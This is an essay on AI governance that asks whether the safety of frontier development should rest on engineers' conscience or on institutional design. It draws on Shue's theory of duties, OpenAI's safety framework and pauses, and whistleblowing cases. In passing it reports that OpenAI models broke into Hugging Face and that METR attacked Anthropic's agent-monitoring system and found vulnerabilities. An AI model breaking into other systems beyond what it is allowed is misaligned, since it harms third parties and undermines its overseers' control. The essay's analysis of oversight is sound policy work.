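# Whether AI safety should rely on individual engineers' restraint or on institutional design

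## The decisions at stake and who makes them

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff decide what data a model learns from, how hard to test it, how tightly to confine it and when to release it. People outside these companies bear some of the risk of those decisions but have little say in them.

Engineers and ethicists have long disagreed about what should keep such outsiders safe. One answer relies on individual restraint, meaning an engineer's own decision to refuse work they judge unsafe or to speak up about it. Another relies on institutional arrangements, meaning standing rules, roles, bodies or incentives that shape what people do, whoever they are. It is easy to want some of both but harder to decide what each should be relied on to do, and that depends first on how a model gets built.

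### From plan to release

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science that independent experts wrote for policymakers. Developers first gather text, images and other material from across the internet, then clean and filter it. When filtering, they can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. An engineer who thinks the filter is too loose can object with little disruption at this stage, because the company has not yet committed its computers to a long training run.

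The next stage is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the data to the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" that holds a broad range of information. Refusing at this stage means declining to start or look after a training run to which the company has committed a great deal of money.

In post-training, engineers shape how the base model behaves. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Engineers alternate between training and testing until the model meets its specification. People have to choose what earns a reward and write up the test results, so an engineer has a good deal to notice and perhaps report, such as a test that the model passed for the wrong reason or a bad result that a colleague left out of the summary.

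During system integration, engineers then make the model usable by adding an interface, web access, filters that block harmful requests or answers, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. The company may deploy the system externally, to customers or the public, or internally, to its own staff. If it releases the model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone can download them, and the company cannot recall them even if staff later object. If it keeps the weights private, staff continue to monitor and update the system, and they can still report harm or press the company to withdraw it.

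These stages overlap, so safety decisions cannot all wait until release. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), on managing the risks of AI agents, keeps three standard stages (design and development, testing and deployment, operation and monitoring) but acknowledges that they suit models whose stages are fairly distinct. An agent, a system that plans and acts by itself, can do damage while it is still in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly sorts precautions by where the model is. During research, the company contains the model in sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments. In internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended (alignment) and monitors it closely. In external deployment, it guards against misuse and misalignment at scale.

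The public and policymakers know little about how companies build, safeguard and test most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights a particular lack of information about systems that run only inside the company. An employee may be the only person in a position to raise an alarm about these systems.

### Who signs off

Many frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes what these frameworks share, including plans for internal and external oversight and a procedure for revising the rules. Otherwise the frameworks differ a good deal. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise the risks of particular domains and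 include risks that are not catastrophic.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives an idea of how sign-off works. It sets two thresholds of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders oversees the process. As OpenAI describes it, the group reviews reports on the model, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. The engineer who ran the tests supplies evidence, but leadership holds the decision right, meaning the recognised authority to approve or stop a step.

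The framework was seriously tested in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment and said it was also holding back its largest planned run. The matter had become more urgent after other OpenAI models exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given to any model. By the end of that month it had gone further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for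 frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The pauses and the proposed requirement all apply well before a model's release.

The August changes included a rule for alarms. When OpenAI's monitoring software identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Without such a rule, an engineer who stops a run is exercising individual restraint rather than following instructions, and may have to answer for the delay.

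### The person, the company and outside bodies

Someone at an AI company can protect outsiders by refusing a task, objecting to a manager or reporting a danger to someone able to act on it. The company can protect them through its safety framework, advisory groups and monitoring. Law and independent scrutiny can provide protection from outside the company. The law is backed by a government's duty to protect, which means keeping others from depriving people of their rights.

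California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act both affect what happens inside a company. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices line up with them. The fit is only partial, because this framework depends on legal thresholds of computing power, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not and also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. There is also no agreed international rule for halting work. In September 2026 OpenAI was still promising to advocate compatible approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

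Independent evaluators have less formal power than a regulator but can examine the companies' work more closely. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In March 2026, it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Evaluators rely on the companies for the access this work requires.

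### What experts owe, and the problem of many hands

Responsibility can be backward-looking, which concerns blame or praise for what has happened, or forward-looking, which is an obligation to see to it that something happens or does not happen. The forward-looking sense is the one that matters for prevention. Hedlund (2022), in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, points out that the responsible person need not have caused the problem or achieve the result alone, since supervising others may be enough. The responsible person must, however, be able to make moral judgements, have some freedom of action and be capable of making a difference.

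Many people may meet those conditions, so a further principle is needed to decide who bears the obligation, and Hedlund discusses several. Those who contributed to a harm might owe its repair, or those who benefit from the technology might owe protection against its ill effects. The obligation might also fall on whoever is best placed or most able to act, allowing for the burden that acting would place on them. At a frontier developer, the obligation can easily fall on different people depending on the principle used. Shareholders and executives stand to gain most from a release, while the engineer reading the test results may be best placed to notice a danger and may risk their job by reporting it.

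According to the argument from capacity and position, people with the knowledge and standing to steer an outcome have a greater obligation to steer it well than people without them. AI experts understand the technology better than others and work on it directly, so they owe more, at least for the effects they can foresee. These include the side effects of software that works exactly as planned. For example, a programmer may build a recommendation algorithm only to hold users' attention, but it may also show them more and more of what they already believe. Ignorance is not always an excuse, because someone who should have known of an unjustified risk but never checked is negligent, while someone who knew of it and went ahead is reckless.

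When many people build a system, individual responsibility is not enough to make it safe, even if all of them are conscientious. A programmer writes one part, on a manager's instructions, for a company with customers and shareholders to satisfy. She may be unable to foresee what the whole system will do, and her part alone may make no difference. This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people each contributed a little. Hedlund gives the example of a project divided among several contract holders, who each answer for one piece but could not reasonably answer for the whole. Similarly, the people who filter the data, set the rewards, run the tests and build the safeguards could all do acceptable work and together release something dangerous.

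One solution is to make a group responsible. It makes sense to hold a company responsible as a body because it has aims and ways of reaching decisions, unlike passengers on a train, who have no procedure for deciding anything together. A profession is a looser group than a company, but its members could pool their knowledge and foresee side effects that none of them would see alone. However, making experts responsible for the direction of a technology also gives them power over it, including over which values it serves. Hedlund found that the EU's early work on AI regulation made designers and other technical experts responsible for building ethics into the technology, but left open which values they should build in and how to choose them.

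Another reply is that the problem of many hands too easily becomes an excuse. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), a philosophical article that draws on existing studies of AI developers, argues that developers are moral agents and that the marketplace has wrongly allowed them not to think about their role. On its reading of those studies, developers see themselves as responsible for more than their job description, but they lack a community that could scrutinise their choices, and their workplaces often make it hard to act on a moral judgement.

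Lawyers have looked for a way to divide responsibility. In weapons technology, manufacturers tend to point to the user, while commanders may blame the limits of the machine. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, suggest that someone can be responsible for signaling a problem without being responsible for solving it. That makes a single engineer's position much easier, since a tester with no power to redesign a model can still report what it did, but it leaves open who must listen to the tester.

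For *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) conducted qualitative interviews with people who have influence over the technology, at research institutions, private companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. They asked about forward-looking responsibility for safety and democracy. The answers differed, but influence emerged as an important basis for distributing responsibility, and several interviewees thought of responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would entail. If responsibility depends on influence, a chief executive has far more of it than a junior engineer, who still has some. Qualitative interviews can show how people reason but cannot establish how common a view is. Because the sample includes legislators and consultants, the interviews are also an uncertain guide to what engineers on a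 training run would accept as their own duty.

### Three positions

The case for relying on conscience is that people write rules for dangers they have already imagined, and an engineer on the spot may recognise one that no rule mentions. Companies also write many of the rules that bind them, and can loosen them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's framework under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Management cannot amend an engineer's conscience, and a company has reason to fear losing engineers with scarce skills. On this view, restraint is the safeguard that remains when the others fail. Documented cases in which a refusal or a warning changed a company's course, after official procedures had failed to stop the danger, would strongly support this view. It would look much weaker if companies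 handed refused work to somebody else, if most people who saw a danger kept quiet, or if conscientious engineers disagreed so widely about what is unsafe that their refusals conflicted.

Those who would rely on institutions want a safeguard that works with ordinary people under everyday conditions. Engineers have salaries to keep and colleagues they like. They get tired, change jobs and talk themselves into bad decisions, and because the work is divided among many people, each sees only a fraction of the system. A rule requiring a test before a run applies to whoever holds the post. Outsiders can read it, criticise it and, where it is law, enforce it. Supporters of institutional design also argue on grounds of legitimacy that strangers' safety should not depend on the private moral opinions of people they never chose.

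The case for institutional design needs examples of rules that stopped valuable work without relying on individual heroism. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 may be one, though the company itself wrote the rules, applied them and announced the result. Institutions that dissolve as soon as they begin to constrain anyone would be evidence against it, but the record is unclear. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting its framework just as its models approached or reached the framework's critical thresholds, but it was also moving safeguards earlier in development, so the new rules may well be stricter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

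A third group would design institutions that help people act on their conscience. They point out that institutions depend on what people tell them. A capability threshold triggers nothing if the tester distorts the result, and a board committee cannot consider a warning it never received. They also claim that people are more willing to speak up when they have a channel for it, protection from reprisal and a listener who must respond. Designers should therefore make honesty less risky and more likely to affect decisions. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does a little of this by making a pause the expected response to doubt, so staff don't have to win an argument first.

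This position should be judged by whether such measures lead to more warnings and whether those warnings change decisions. It would fail if the protection existed only on paper, or if reporting channels mostly took in complaints without acting on them and helped the company deflect criticism. If good rules worked just as well with timid staff as with brave ones, individual conscience would add nothing, and the case for relying on institutions alone would be stronger.

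## The duty to protect rights and what it asks of institutions

The philosophy of rights offers a stronger form of the argument that strangers should not have to depend on engineers' private opinions. If people have a right to physical safety, somebody owes them arrangements that secure it. A society that relies on engineers' decency instead has failed those people, even if the engineers turn out to be decent. The best-known version of this claim is in the American philosopher Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980). The book deals with hunger and US foreign policy, but its account of duties applies to most dangers that some people create for others.

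### Shue's three duties

Philosophers have often divided rights into negative rights, which others satisfy by leaving a person alone, and positive rights, which others satisfy by providing something. Security from assault was the standard example of a negative right, and food of a positive one. Because leaving people alone seems to require no resources, security looked more urgent, and some doubted that there was a right to food at all.

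Shue attacks this sorting in his second chapter. A duty not to hit people isn't enough to keep them safe, because people lose their tempers and some like to see what they can get away with. Safety also requires police, courts and prisons, and taxes to pay for them. By contrast, people who already grow or earn enough to feed themselves may only need others not to interfere, and some governments do interfere. *Legal Duties*, a guide from the Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR), gives the example of states that block food or medical supplies to groups they disfavour.

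Shue therefore classifies duties instead of rights. He argues that every basic right brings three duties: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from others who would deprive them of it, and to aid those who lose it anyway. A right is basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it. For example, people can hardly enjoy freedom of assembly if anyone is free to beat them up for assembling. UN bodies later adapted the scheme into duties to "respect, protect and fulfil", and South Africa's constitution uses nearly the same words.

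Shue summarizes the duty to protect as having two parts, enforcing the duty to avoid depriving and "designing institutions that avoid the creation of strong incentives to violate" that duty. Enforcement deals with people who do wrong, while institutional design deals with ordinary people whose circumstances reward them for doing harm. Shue holds that institutions should not depend on more restraint than individuals or companies can manage.

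In Shue's main example, a landowner who grows much of a village's staple food accepts a lucrative contract to grow flowers for export instead. He needs fewer workers, the price of food rises, and children in the village go hungry. No one breaks the law or sets out to do harm, but Shue argues that the hunger still results from human decisions, including the decision to have institutions that permit such a contract. Elizabeth Ashford, another philosopher of human rights, uses a harsher example to explain why design matters. In a society that depends on slavery, reformers could ask each slaveholder to free their slaves, but each would give up a great deal without knowing whether the others would follow. A coordinated reform can succeed where separate appeals to conscience fail.

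A race between AI companies is more like both examples than like a burglary. A developer that punishes staff for falsifying tests, but also pays them a large bonus for launching on time, enforces its rules but neglects the design of its incentives.

### The argument for AI

Applied to frontier developers, the case runs as follows:

1. People outside these companies have a right to physical security.
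2. Reckless development of advanced AI threatens that security.
3. A right to something includes a claim that others secure it against standard threats.
4. If only the goodwill of those who pose a threat stands between people and harm, nobody has secured their right.
5. So somebody owes outsiders institutions that restrain reckless development.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The third is more controversial because it is nearly Shue's definition of a right. He defines a moral right as the basis for a justified demand that society guarantee people's actual enjoyment of something against standard threats. *Wrong about Rights*, a scathing review in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that this definition already contains his conclusion. The reviewer argues that a person's right not to be murdered gives everyone else a duty not to murder them, but it does not follow that everyone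 else must also stop third parties from doing so. The reviewer also argues that people's deep interest in something does not show that others must provide it.

The objection has some force, since defining a duty doesn't prove that it exists. But an unprotected right would leave its holder with very little, and courts have reasoned much as Shue does. In *X and Y v The Netherlands*, the European Court of Human Rights found that the state had violated the right to private life because its law left a gap in the prosecution of rape, although the state itself had not interfered with anyone. In *Plattform "Ärzte für das Leben" v Austria*, an anti-abortion group complained that police had failed to protect its marches from counter-demonstrators. The court rejected Austria's argument that freedom of assembly only forbids the state to interfere, but it ruled against the group because the police had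 done enough. A state can therefore have a duty to protect people without having to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. A libertarian can correctly reply that these judges were interpreting a treaty, not settling a moral question. But libertarians who accept a state usually want it to run police and courts, so they need to explain why people may demand them.

Even someone who accepts the duty to protect may give it low priority. Notes from a philosophy course at Pomona College suggest that violating someone's rights may generally be worse than failing to secure them, and that Shue's account does not settle which duties come first. They also give a counterexample: leaving a child to drown in a bathtub does far more harm than a feeble attempt at a beating. Some protective measures might also matter less than other social goals. The AI argument can therefore show that having no safeguards at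 all is wrong, but not that every safeguard is justified.

The fourth premise bears most directly on engineers. If A is safe today only because B is in a good mood, Shue would say that A has no guarantee, since B's mood could change at any moment. An engineer's conscience is steadier than a mood, but outsiders are in a similar position because they cannot inspect it or appeal against it, and they will not know when the engineer changes jobs.

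Institutions are also staffed by people, so every safeguard depends in the end on somebody's goodwill. An inspector can look the other way, and a judge can be lazy. This is why the premise mentions only the goodwill of those who pose the threat. An inspector who gains nothing from a release needs less virtue to judge it honestly than an executive whose shares will rise. Several people who check one another also need less virtue than one person acting alone.

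The premise therefore counts against individual restraint and also against safety frameworks that a company writes, applies and can rewrite. Such a framework is an institutional arrangement to the company's engineers, but outsiders still depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 may have made people safer, but outsiders could not have insisted on them. The argument implies that conscience is not enough, not that it is useless, so someone who thinks institutions work only when conscientious people run them can accept every step.

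### Risk before harm

The second premise has a gap. If a right to physical security is only a right not to be injured, a developer whose reckless release risks strangers' lives but injures nobody has violated no one's right, and outsiders have no grounds for complaint until someone is hurt.

Reeves (2015), in *Standard Threats*, tries to close this gap by arguing that institutions violate human rights mostly by imposing risks, and that injury is neither necessary nor sufficient for a violation. In one comparison, a man kidnaps and tortures a neighbour in a state that polices crime well. In another state, the same thing happens after a run of similar attacks in a region where the authorities do not reliably investigate crimes. The victims suffer equally, but only the second state seems to have violated its victim's human rights, because it did not guard against the threat as well as the first.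 Likewise, a fatal crash on reasonably safe roads, where nobody was negligent, does not violate anyone's human rights.

Reeves models this on negligence law, in which people owe one another a certain standard of care. Roughly, he holds that an institution violates human rights if it raises the risk to people's most important interests above an acceptable background level. He makes an exception for intentional harm, which may be wrong for other reasons. This account is practical for regulation because an agency deciding whether a company may train a model can know what tests the company ran and what precautions it took, even though it cannot know whether the model will hurt anyone.

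*The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2015) shows why the possibility of harm to others is not enough to make a risk unacceptable. Apart from purely private conduct, nearly everything people do could harm somebody, so this test cannot separate good risks from bad ones. People think it can because they judge the risk after the accident. Suppose two developers release identical models with the same undiscovered flaw, and criminals find the flaw in only one of them. In hindsight, only one developer caused a disaster, even though both did the same thing when they released their models. A duty of care can distinguish permissible risks from impermissible ones, but somebody has to spell out what that duty requires.

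That is difficult, and small risks to many people make it harder. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would kill 8,000 people at random out of eight billion. Each person's chance of dying is one in 100 million, which few people would call a violation of their rights, yet the expected number of deaths is 80. Rights belong to individuals, so assessing each person's risk separately may miss the danger. The problem disappears if the accident would kill everyone, because each person then faces the full 1% risk and it is easy to object on behalf of any one of them. Between these cases, a standard of care has to reflect the total expected harm as well as each person's risk, which philosophers who dislike adding up harms across people will find uncomfortable.

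Theorists also dispute what makes a threat "standard". Shue declined to explain the term fully. Reeves notes that James Nickel, another theorist of human rights, emphasises dangers that people have already experienced. On that reading, an unprecedented catastrophe might not count, and AI developers would owe protection only against familiar harms such as fraud and hacking. Reeves's account depends on the level of risk, so a new danger can qualify if there is good evidence for it. That approach seems better for technology, since it would be odd if the first victims of every invention had no right to protection from it. The dispute matters less for hacking, because OpenAI models have already broken into another company's platform.

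Reeves deliberately discusses only institutions and takes no position on how individuals should treat one another. His account supports holding a government or a large company to a standard of care. It does not establish whether one engineer who works on a risky model violates anyone's rights, which probably depends on how much that engineer controls.

### Who owes the institutions

The conclusion of the AI argument is that "somebody" owes outsiders institutions. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that rights of this sort are a problem when nobody in particular has the duty to fulfill them. If a stranger assaults me, I know who wronged me, because everybody has a duty not to assault me. But if nobody feeds me, no one in particular has wronged me unless an institution has already given someone the job. O'Neill concludes that nobody can properly claim a right to goods or services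 until such an institution exists. Protection from dangerous AI is a service too. Worse, the argument requires somebody to create the institution, and nobody has that job either.

Moorman (2022), in *Against the Classical Distinction Between Positive and Negative Human Rights*, treats Stephanie Collins's later version as the strongest because Collins had to answer O'Neill's critics. Collins agrees that people have no human right to the goods themselves. She proposes a right to consideration, which requires those able to help to take a person's needs seriously when deciding what to do. Even on this modest view, a developer that never asked how a release might affect people outside the company would wrong them, whatever the institutions look like.

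Shue's defenders have several replies to O'Neill. Moorman contends that the objection fails against his model, and suggests a revised idea of "closeness" to help decide who should do what. The idea goes back to Cicero, who thought duties of generosity were strongest towards country and family and weak towards strangers. For AI, closeness to the danger would be a more useful measure than kinship. Reeves cites two further replies. Ashford questions the picture of one wrongdoer and one victim, because many serious deprivations come from the combined behaviour of a great many people. Adam Etinson points out that vagueness troubles any abstract right, including the supposedly negative ones, and doubts that a right has to be claimable.

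Etinson's point is persuasive here. Everyone may have a duty not to impose reckless risks, but nobody can say precisely which training runs are reckless until someone sets a standard. This negative duty therefore needs an institution to specify what it requires, much as the positive duty does.

The claimability objection is also weaker for AI than for world hunger, because there are few frontier developers and each operates under governments that can already pass laws and send inspectors. Those governments forbid residents to protect themselves by breaking into a data centre and switching it off, so it is hard for them to argue that nobody has a duty to protect those residents. Other criteria for assigning the duty, such as who is able to act or who benefits from the technology, also lead to governments and the companies themselves.

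Outsiders in other countries are harder to protect. A model trained in California can help someone attack a hospital in Kenya, whose government has no authority over the developer. Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, argues that Shue's reasoning leads to a duty to establish a world government, because no lesser body could guarantee everyone's rights. A world government would need the power to coerce, and that power would threaten other rights that Shue wants to guarantee. If Woodward is right, nobody can secure all these rights together.

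A defender of the AI argument can ask for less. Shue demands protection against standard threats, and the *Plattform* judgment shows that a protector can fulfil its duty without succeeding every time. If the governments that host frontier developers agreed to common limits and let one another check compliance, they might greatly reduce the risk to foreigners without a world police force. They have no such agreement now. Woodward's dilemma is still a warning to anyone who wants an AI regulator strong enough to stop every dangerous project on earth, since people would then need protection from the regulator.

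### What individuals owe in the meantime

Good institutions take years to build, and engineers have to make decisions in the meantime. *Human rights and assigned duties*, an article on companies, makes a helpful distinction between unconditional and conditional duties. Unconditional duties bind everyone, whatever others do. Conditional duties belong to a division of labour in which each agent has particular tasks, and others acquire back-up duties when the assigned agent fails to do its part. A company must never directly violate people's rights or sabotage the division of labour through corruption or tax evasion. If the state fails to protect people, the company may also have to take on some of the protecting.

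The same reasoning can apply to a person. The duty to avoid depriving others holds whether or not a regulator has acted, so an engineer who knows that a step would expose strangers to serious danger already has a reason to refuse it. Hiding a bad result from a government evaluator resembles tax evasion because it stops someone else from doing their part. Back-up duties are less definite. If no public body tests models, somebody inside the company should, but a junior engineer cannot do a regulator's job alone. Her duty depends on what she can find out, whom she can reach, and how much she would have to sacrifice.

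Where institutions are missing, people also have a duty to help create them. Pogge (1995) describes a duty to avoid, where possible, imposing on one's compatriots a social order that leaves them without secure access to basic necessities. On this view, people who uphold a bad arrangement share responsibility for it, even if each behaves well in private. Pogge is concerned with poverty, but the same reasoning applies to AI safety. An AI executive who follows strict rules at work but lobbies against any law that would bind competitors has done only part of what outsiders can expect. An engineer has less influence, but she can still argue for outside inspection or decline to help defeat it.

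How much an individual engineer must do remains vague, which is a weakness of relying on individuals. O'Neill worries that when many people could help in many different ways, each can conclude that somebody else will. Assigning the work to named bodies would remove that excuse and spare conscientious people from doing more than their share.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the nearest thing to an international agreement on how to divide these duties. The political scientist John Ruggie wrote them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people against abuses by others, including companies, through laws, policies and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding causing or contributing to harm and dealing with the harm they cause.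 Both have a part in providing remedies for victims.

The earlier UN framework behind the Principles deliberately separates the duties of companies from those of states. It calls companies "specialized economic organs" whose responsibilities "cannot and should not simply mirror the duties of States" (quoted in Hsieh, 2021). Voters do not elect a company's directors, which is a good reason not to give a company a government's tasks. But a company's responsibility to respect rights covers all internationally recognised rights, so it may not respect privacy and ignore the right to life.

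The Principles call for companies to back good intentions with human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a company looks for the harm it might do, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked and reports on it. For an AI developer, due diligence would naturally include testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Under the Principles, companies are responsible for respecting rights even where the state fails to protect them. However, the Principles are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations, so a company that ignores them faces legal penalties only where national law imposes some.

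Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, point out that international human rights law mainly addresses states, and they want the organisations that build AI to carry more of the burden. Under their proposal, an advanced system would itself predict which of its possible actions might violate negative rights, such as the right to life, and discard them before acting. A legal body would decide what counts as a violation. They leave positive rights largely to the state, so the proposal covers the duty to avoid depriving and relies on governments for much of the rest.

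An employee has no equivalent list of duties under the UN Principles. Under the Principles, companies should set out what they expect of their staff and assign responsibility for preventing harm to the appropriate level and function, with enough money and oversight. A tester at a company that does this knows who must receive a bad result and what that person must do about it. If a company fails to do this, an employee can complain that management has not met an international standard, which is a stronger basis for a complaint than a private scruple but does not give the employee authority to stop anything.

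### A dangerous model close to release

Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a model when its testers discover that the model can find unknown flaws in hospital software and write working attacks. Customers are waiting, and a rival seems likely to launch something similar.

The duty to avoid depriving falls first on the company. It must not hand attackers a tool that endangers patients, and on Reeves's account it can violate patients' rights by releasing the model carelessly even if no hospital ever goes offline. The company may not have to shelve the model, because hospitals could use the same ability to find and repair their flaws. It might give defenders early access while it builds safeguards for everyone else. It must also protect the model from theft before any launch. Testers should report their findings accurately, and an engineer has a strong reason to refuse if a manager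 tells them to switch off a safeguard.

*Human rights and assigned duties* treats the duty not to violate rights as unconditional, so the company cannot excuse its own release by arguing that a rival's release will put the danger into the world anyway. Reeves's standard is harder to apply, because a second tool may add little risk if attackers already have an equally good one. But he measures risk against an acceptable background level, and a reckless rival does not make a high level acceptable. This is a serious problem for the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release. The clause is easier to defend if the company first shows that its own release would not add to the danger.

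The duty to protect falls mainly on the state. To enforce it, the state can require a test for this kind of ability, have someone independent check the result, and block a release that fails. It can also design better incentives by applying the same rule to rivals, so that a cautious company does not lose customers to a careless one, and by making developers pay for damage they could have prevented. Inside the company, managers can stop tying testers' bonuses to the launch date. With changes like these, testers no longer need unusual courage to report bad news.

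Aid begins before anyone is harmed. The company can tell software makers about the flaws so they have time to fix them, and hospitals can arrange to keep treating patients if their computers fail. After an attack, the company should cut off the attackers' access and help repair the damage. Shue would extend the duty to others who can help, including governments and security firms that did nothing wrong. If the company has published the model's weights, it cannot cut off access, and hospitals may need help for as long as copies of the model circulate.

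## When safety demands too much self-control

The duty to protect includes designing institutions that do not rely on more restraint than people can manage, so it matters how much that is. An arrangement places a self-control demand on people when it works only if they act against strong incentives. For example, a tester whose bonus depends on an on-time launch has to be willing to lose the bonus whenever the test results are bad.

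### What makes a demand unreasonable

Almost every job takes some self-control, so needing some is not in itself a flaw in an arrangement. Whether it demands too much depends largely on what people could lose by holding firm, such as income, a career or the right to stay in the country. It also depends on how often they must hold firm, since someone who can turn down one large temptation may not manage a small one every week for years. The last factor is how much they want to go ahead. At a frontier developer, the reasons to do so include money, the status of having built the best model, and curiosity. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, told a hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

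It also matters how far the demand exceeds what most people in that position manage. So a demand for self-control is unreasonable if the arrangement would probably fail with the people likely to hold the job, and if someone could redesign it without unacceptable drawbacks so that it required less self-control. Sometimes no such redesign is possible, as when a tired sailor alone at sea has to stay awake through a storm.

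A demand for self-control can be unreasonable even when people are able to meet it. Suppose a shopkeeper leaves the day's takings in an open drawer all year. Every assistant can and should leave the money alone, and deserves blame for taking it. The shopkeeper is still being foolish, because over a year somebody probably will take it. Similarly, an engineer who falsifies a test for a bonus usually cannot appeal to "ought implies can", the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do, because she was able to refuse. Outsiders can still complain that the company let their safety depend on her refusal.

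Philosophers also disagree about whether morality itself may require very large sacrifices. *What We Owe to Ourselves* (Muñoz 2019) uses donating a kidney and running into a burning building as examples of good deeds beyond the call of duty. The standard explanation for why such acts are optional is that morality leaves people some room to pursue their own interests. That dispute is about what a person owes, whereas a demand for self-control concerns what others can safely count on. A strict moralist may hold that an engineer must give up everything she owns rather than endanger strangers, and still expect few engineers to do it. A more lenient one may regard the sacrifice as heroic but optional, which would mean that a company relying on it is relying on something its engineers don't owe. Both have reason to want an arrangement that doesn't depend on such sacrifices.

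### Kokotajlo's $2 million

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024. OpenAI's agreement for departing staff barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who declined to sign could lose all their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned. Kokotajlo's equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He thought it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth.

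Kokotajlo refused to sign because, as TIME reported, he wanted to keep his "freedom to speak up". He was risking the money for the right to criticise OpenAI, since the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still prevented him from revealing its secrets. He later wrote that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

After press coverage, OpenAI backed down and promised not to cancel vested equity. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* (2024) reproduces a statement by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Kokotajlo may therefore have lost nothing, but when he made his decision he had to assume he would lose his equity.

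He faced an extreme cost, but he had to resist only once, and he was leaving anyway. It is hard to tell how unusual he was, because people who signed the agreement could not mention it. Anyone who judged OpenAI's staff by its public critics would have missed everyone who had accepted the terms and kept quiet.

OpenAI created this demand for self-control by adding a clause to a contract, and it could end the demand by removing the clause. A researcher with Kokotajlo's convictions who left under the new terms could criticise the company without risking the family's savings. Other financial pressure remains. In July, Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a researcher who had just left OpenAI to start a company and was anxious about his locked-up OpenAI equity, which he called a "huge proportion of my net worth". Ho was not trying to warn anyone, but a person in his position who did would lose some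 of their own savings if the warning lowered the company's value, even if nobody threatened them.

### What people predict and what they do

In 2012 psychologists at VU University in Amsterdam reported an experiment that compared what students thought they would do with what other students did. A stern, formally dressed experimenter told each of 149 participants that he had cut six people off from all sight and sound in a study in Rome. They had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had ignored two who asked to stop. He said he wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive, and asked the participant to write a statement persuading fellow students to take part. It had to include words such as "exciting" and "superb" and leave out the dangers. The participant had three minutes alone to think and seven more to write. The room contained forms for reporting the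 experimenter anonymously to a research committee.

About 77% wrote the statement, 14% refused and 9% reported him. Most of those who reported him had also written the statement. The psychologists also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Only 4% expected to comply, while 65% expected to report the experimenter. Only 19% thought the average student at their university would comply.

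The students had little to lose by refusing, since they could withdraw without penalty and the experimenter offered only a vague prospect of paid work later. Personality tests did not distinguish those who complied from those who refused or reported him, though with only 21 refusers and 14 reporters the psychologists could easily have missed a moderate difference.

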